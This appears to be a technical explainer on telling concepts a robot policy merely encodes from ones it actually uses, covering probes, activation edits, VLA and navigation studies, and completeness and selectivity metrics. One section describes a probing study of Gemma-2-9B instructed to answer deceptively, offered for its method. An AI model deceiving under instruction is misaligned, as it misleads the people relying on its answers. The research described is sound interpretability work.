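Checking what a feature does takes longer, because an edited movement changes everything the robot sees afterwards. Jin and colleagues used five runs per task for each feature and each strength of edit, or 50 runs for a set of ten tasks. The autoencoders for their real robot have 8,192 features. If each run took 20 seconds, including putting the objects back, testing every feature at one strength on ten tasks would take about 2,300 hours for a single layer. They therefore ranked the features first and tested only three to five from each ranking. Simulation is faster, but Grant and colleagues' study of six policies still used more than 420,000 runs and about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

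When Jin and colleagues retrained the same autoencoder from different random starting values, at most two of the five highest-ranked features reappeared. Anyone who retrains the autoencoder would therefore probably have to rename many of the features and repeat the checks, and the same is likely after further training of the policy. A concept bottleneck takes more work up front because it needs labels, but the labels fix in advance what each value is supposed to mean, and a person can test a value's effect on the next action by changing it and rerunning a small network.

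## How can one tell a concept the policy uses from one that can only be read out?

One has to change the concept inside the policy and check whether the action changes to match more often than it does after a random edit of the same size. An accurate probe isn't enough, because it only shows that the concept can be read out.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a red cup, and a probe trained on the policy's activations predicts "red cup" correctly in 19 frames out of 20. This shows that the colour can be recovered from the activations, but not that the arm reaches for the cup because it is red. The arm might reach for whatever stands in the middle of the table, and in that case it would do the same with a blue cup.

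It is easier to mistake a concept that can be read out for one the policy uses when the input is an image than when it is a low-dimensional state. The pole task supplies four numbers, and balancing the pole depends on all of them. A large vision network has learned from pictures of all kinds, so it encodes colours, materials and lettering that make no difference to most robot tasks. A probe for any of these would probably do well.

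### Robots that pick up the wrong object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, show that a concept can be readable from a model without controlling the robot. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The main simulated test used LIBERO-Object, a set of ten scenes in which the arm must put a named grocery item in a basket. They also tested the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes.

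Each scene stayed the same, and only the item named in the instruction changed. For example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with the milk in view and within reach. The table shows how often the arm reached for each item and how often it completed the task with that item.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the new item | Completed with it | Went for the original item | Completed with it |
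|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In at least four out of five runs, the arm reached for an item that the instruction no longer named. The usual success rate does not reveal this problem, because all four policies completed at least 98% of the LIBERO-Object tasks with the original instructions.

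The policies don't ignore language entirely, though. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in the instruction with random nouns, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the policy still completed the original task. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed it in 97% of runs with random nouns and 65% with a random sentence. On LIBERO-Goal, another set of tasks, the figures were 82% and 12%. The other three policies also fell to 12% or less on LIBERO-Goal with a random sentence.

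Grant and colleagues found a similar difference and attributed it to how clearly the scene identifies the task. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed 32% of runs on LIBERO-Object but only 6% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene leaves more doubt about what to do. It also completed the task in 29 of 30 runs when the instruction told it not to. Yet a linear probe distinguished the kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy.

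### Where the instruction loses its influence

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the requested item could be read from the two VLAs' activations. They averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens and trained linear probes to predict the item. The probes were almost perfect, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on these tasks. A probe could therefore still read "milk" from the activations when the arm picked up the ketchup.

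This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes read the positions where the word "milk" enters the network. A probe on the raw word embeddings would presumably do as well, but the study reports no such baseline. The result rules out the explanation that the network erases the word during processing, but it doesn't show that the network has matched the word to the carton in the picture.

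The next test followed the instruction's effect on the movement. Like π0.5, the other three policies refine random noise into a movement in several steps, each of which passes through many layers. Jiang and colleagues applied each policy's own output step to the activations after every layer, which gives a rough version of the movement at that point. They compared it with the version under the original instruction:

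D = (1/d) ‖â_q − â_orig‖²,

where â_q is the movement under the changed instruction q, â_orig is the movement under the original one, and d is the number of values compared. The camera images and the starting noise were the same, so any difference came from the instruction.

Random sentences generally produced the largest differences. Naming another item in the scene had a smaller effect, and naming an absent object had the smallest. The word "milk" therefore affects how the policy computes the movement. But D measures only how far the movement shifts, not whether it shifts towards the milk. The measurements also come from a single successful run per policy.

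Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the movement through attention, which lets one token take in information from others. Instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and under 2% on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. In GR00T, they supplied 12% to 23%.

The researchers call this contribution weak, but a quarter of the total isn't obviously small, since an instruction has far fewer tokens than the images. The shares are also a poor guide to how much the instruction matters. In π0.5, the share was about 15 times higher on LIBERO than on RoboTwin, but a random sentence reduced success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and RoboTwin's standard setting.

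One example suggests that the policy lost the link between the word and the picture. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the item's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the arm picked it up.

Fine-tuning may have encouraged this. Jiang and colleagues split the activations of π0.5's instruction tokens into 12 components and measured how much of each one's variation the scene or the requested item alone could explain:

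U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T and U_target = R²_ST − R²_S.

The scene explains a share R²_S of the variation, the requested item explains R²_T, and the two together explain R²_ST. After fine-tuning, U_scene was higher and U_target lower for all 12 components, at every analysed layer from the second onwards. If each training scene nearly always comes with the same request, a policy can learn to infer the item from the scene, much as the Pong agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle.

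That explanation fits the wrong choices, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have established a cause. They changed the instructions and measured the activations without editing them, so they can't tell at what point the requested item stops influencing the movement.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, came closer to locating it in the same two VLAs. They ran each policy with the original instruction and with a changed one, then copied one layer's activations from the first run into the second. The effect of layer ℓ is

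AcP(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_ℓ^clean) − M(a_ℓ^corrupt),

where M is the error in the predicted movement compared with a recorded demonstration. The first term is the error after copying and the second is the error without it. If copying a layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

Swapping directions, such as "left" for "right", had especially large effects, whereas naming absent objects had little effect. In GR00T, swapping directions had some of the largest effects on the movement but changed the overall pattern of activations relatively little. The size of a change in the activations is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the movement. The test used frames from recorded demonstrations, so it shows where the instruction influences the next movement but not whether the robot would follow the instruction.

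### Navigation policies

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studies four policies that follow directions such as "walk towards the stairs". The policies receive the current camera image and some earlier ones, and output steps forward, turns and stops.

To find out what the policies rely on, the researchers blurred parts of the image at 200 saved decision points and measured how much the planned path changed. Depending on the policy, between 48% and 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels lay in regions that a person had marked as relevant. The researchers also deleted words from the instruction, and the most influential word was in the relevant part 34% to 51% of the time. The policies thus also responded to things that a person would consider irrelevant.

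Blurring the remembered images showed that an effect on single actions doesn't predict the effect on a whole run. The table gives success rates when the researchers blurred a share of these images, oldest first.

| Policy | None blurred | 50% blurred | 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| AwareVLN | 58% | 49% | 16% |
| DualVLN | 49% | 44% | 22% |
| NaVILA | 50% | 49% | 14% |

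Blurring the memory changed CorrectNav's individual actions quite a lot, but it still had the highest success rate. AwareVLN's actions changed less, yet its success rate fell much further. A policy can recover from a changed action if it can use later images or the instruction to correct its course.

The researchers also edited DualVLN's activations. The model was trained to output arrows instead of direction words, but its network still contains value vectors associated with words such as "left" and "right". The researchers strengthened the "left" vectors and suppressed the "right" ones, using the method that Häon and colleagues applied to robot arms. Left turns rose by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%. When they strengthened "forward" and suppressed turning, left turns fell by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. These changes are in the expected direction, but they come from five episodes,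 and the study reports no random edits for comparison.

A second edit had a better control, a random vector. AwareVLN sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts, and switching to a fisheye camera reduced this from 12% to 3% of decisions. The researchers computed the average difference between activations that precede reasoning and those that precede direct action, and added it to the activations at one layer. At a strength of 2, the model reasoned in 90% of decisions, compared with 2.6% for the random vector.

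That direction clearly controls whether the model writes out its reasoning, which is a behaviour and not a property of the scene. So the result doesn't show that any concept mentioned in the reasoning affects the route.

On a real robot, the success rate rose from 37% to 74% with this edit. The researchers applied it only after an operator saw the unedited policy fail, so the 74% includes both the runs that succeeded without the edit and the failed runs that succeeded on a further attempt with it. They didn't report how often a second attempt succeeded without the edit.

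### Features that a probe finds but a model hardly uses

A probe can also find something the model uses and still be misleading about which parts of it matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) showed this in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Gemma-2-9B doesn't process images or control movement, so the result is useful here mainly for its method.

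Their probe distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked these first by how closely each feature's direction matches the probe's, and then separately by how much a small change in the feature shifts the model's output between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

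Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

The difference is one of degree. The gap was much smaller in a test that ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. In one breakdown, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the shared features may represent a leaning towards the answer "True" rather than whether the statement is true.

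### A sequence of tests

A policy without a bottleneck has no concept value to change, so an investigator must first find the concept in the activations and then check that an edit changes what it should. The tests for "red cup" could go as follows.

1. Train a probe for the colour, then train the same kind of probe on control labels. To make these, give each cup an arbitrary label by tossing a coin. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the colours, its accuracy may reflect its own flexibility. A large gap is good evidence that the colour is easy to read, but not that the policy uses it.
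2. Remove the colour from the activations and let the policy choose again. If the action changes, the colour may matter, but the edit may also have removed something else or produced activations that never occur normally. If nothing changes, the removal may have been incomplete.
3. Replace "red" with "blue". This gives a more specific prediction, because the arm should now do what it does with blue cups. If it doesn't, the policy may store the colour in a second place that the edit missed.
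4. Make random edits of the same size in the same layer. Jin and colleagues point out that a changed action alone doesn't distinguish a meaningful effect from noise. When Grant and colleagues copied activations from one task into another on a real arm, the arm did the copied task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random edits of the same size, it did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23. This comparison rules out mere disturbance, but not the possibility that the edit worked through something other than the named concept.
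5. Check that other concepts, such as the cup's position, keep their values. This can reveal side effects, but only on concepts for which someone has trained a probe.
6. Let the edited policy run from start to finish, and compare it with unedited and randomly edited runs. This shows whether the effect lasts over a whole run, but not what caused it, because a robot can fail for many reasons.

### Completeness and selectivity

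*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) provides two measures of whether an edit worked. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the intended concept, and selectivity is how little it changed others. (Some earlier work on probing uses "selectivity" for the gap between real and control labels.) Both measures rely on validation probes, which are trained separately from the probes used to make the edit.

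Let P̂ be the probabilities that a validation probe assigns to the concept's values after the edit, and P* the probabilities it should assign. The distance δ between them is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a replacement, P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*).

For a removal, P* gives each of the k possible values the same probability, and

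completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*).

For another concept j, let P_j and P̂_j be the probabilities before and after the edit. Then

selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂_j, P_j)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from P_j. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, so Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

They tested this on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural and were supposed to leave the other noun's number ("keys") unchanged. The table shows final-layer results for two methods that remove a concept and two that replace its value.

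| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers to find the concept, so the difference in their results comes mostly from INLP removing the concept and AlterRep replacing it. One possible reason is that a noun has to be singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to activations in which number is missing. The validation probes were not trained on such activations either, so their outputs may make removal look less complete than it is.

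AlterRep had the highest harmonic mean in the last three layers, while FGSM and similar methods did better in the first nine. These results for BERT's grammar may not carry over to a policy's concepts, so someone testing a robot policy would have to measure both scores again for each layer.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot arm sorts cups, putting red ones in the left tray and blue ones in the right, and makes few mistakes. In its training demonstrations, red cups were nearly always on the left half of the table and blue ones on the right. A researcher wants to know whether the arm's policy uses colour, and tests one of its layers on 200 saved frames.

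| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the colour | 95% accurate | 56% with control labels |
| Removing the colour | Tray changes in 5% of frames | 5% with random edits |
| Replacing the colour | Tray changes in 6% of frames | 6.5% with random edits |
| Replacing the position | Tray changes in 81% of frames | 6.5% with random edits |

The probe easily passes its control, but the removal test is inconclusive because the validation probe still gives the original colour a probability of 0.80 after the removal. With two colours, the target is 0.50 for each, so δ is 0.30 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40.

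The replacement works much better. The validation probe gives the new colour a probability of 0.92, so completeness is 0.92. The probability that another probe gives to "the cup is on the left" falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. With m = 0.90, selectivity is 1 − 0.04/0.90, or about 0.96.

The edit therefore changed the colour and barely changed the position, but the chosen tray changed in only 12 of 200 frames, compared with 13 of 200 after random edits. Samples of this size could miss a true difference of about 4 or 5 percentage points, but not one large enough for the colour to decide most choices. Replacing the position changed the chosen tray in 162 frames, so edits to this layer can affect the choice.

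The investigator replaces the colour in the activations at every step of 50 rollouts, and the arm changes trays in 3. Random edits also change the tray in 3 of 50. Next, without editing activations, the investigator puts real red cups on the right half of the table. The arm takes 44 of 50 to the right tray, where the blue cups belong.

In these scenes, the policy sorts by position although its activations contain the colour. It might still use the colour when the position doesn't help, so the investigator should repeat the tests with cups in the middle of the table. If replacing the colour there changes which tray the policy chooses, the policy uses the concept, but only where the demonstrations gave it no easier cue.
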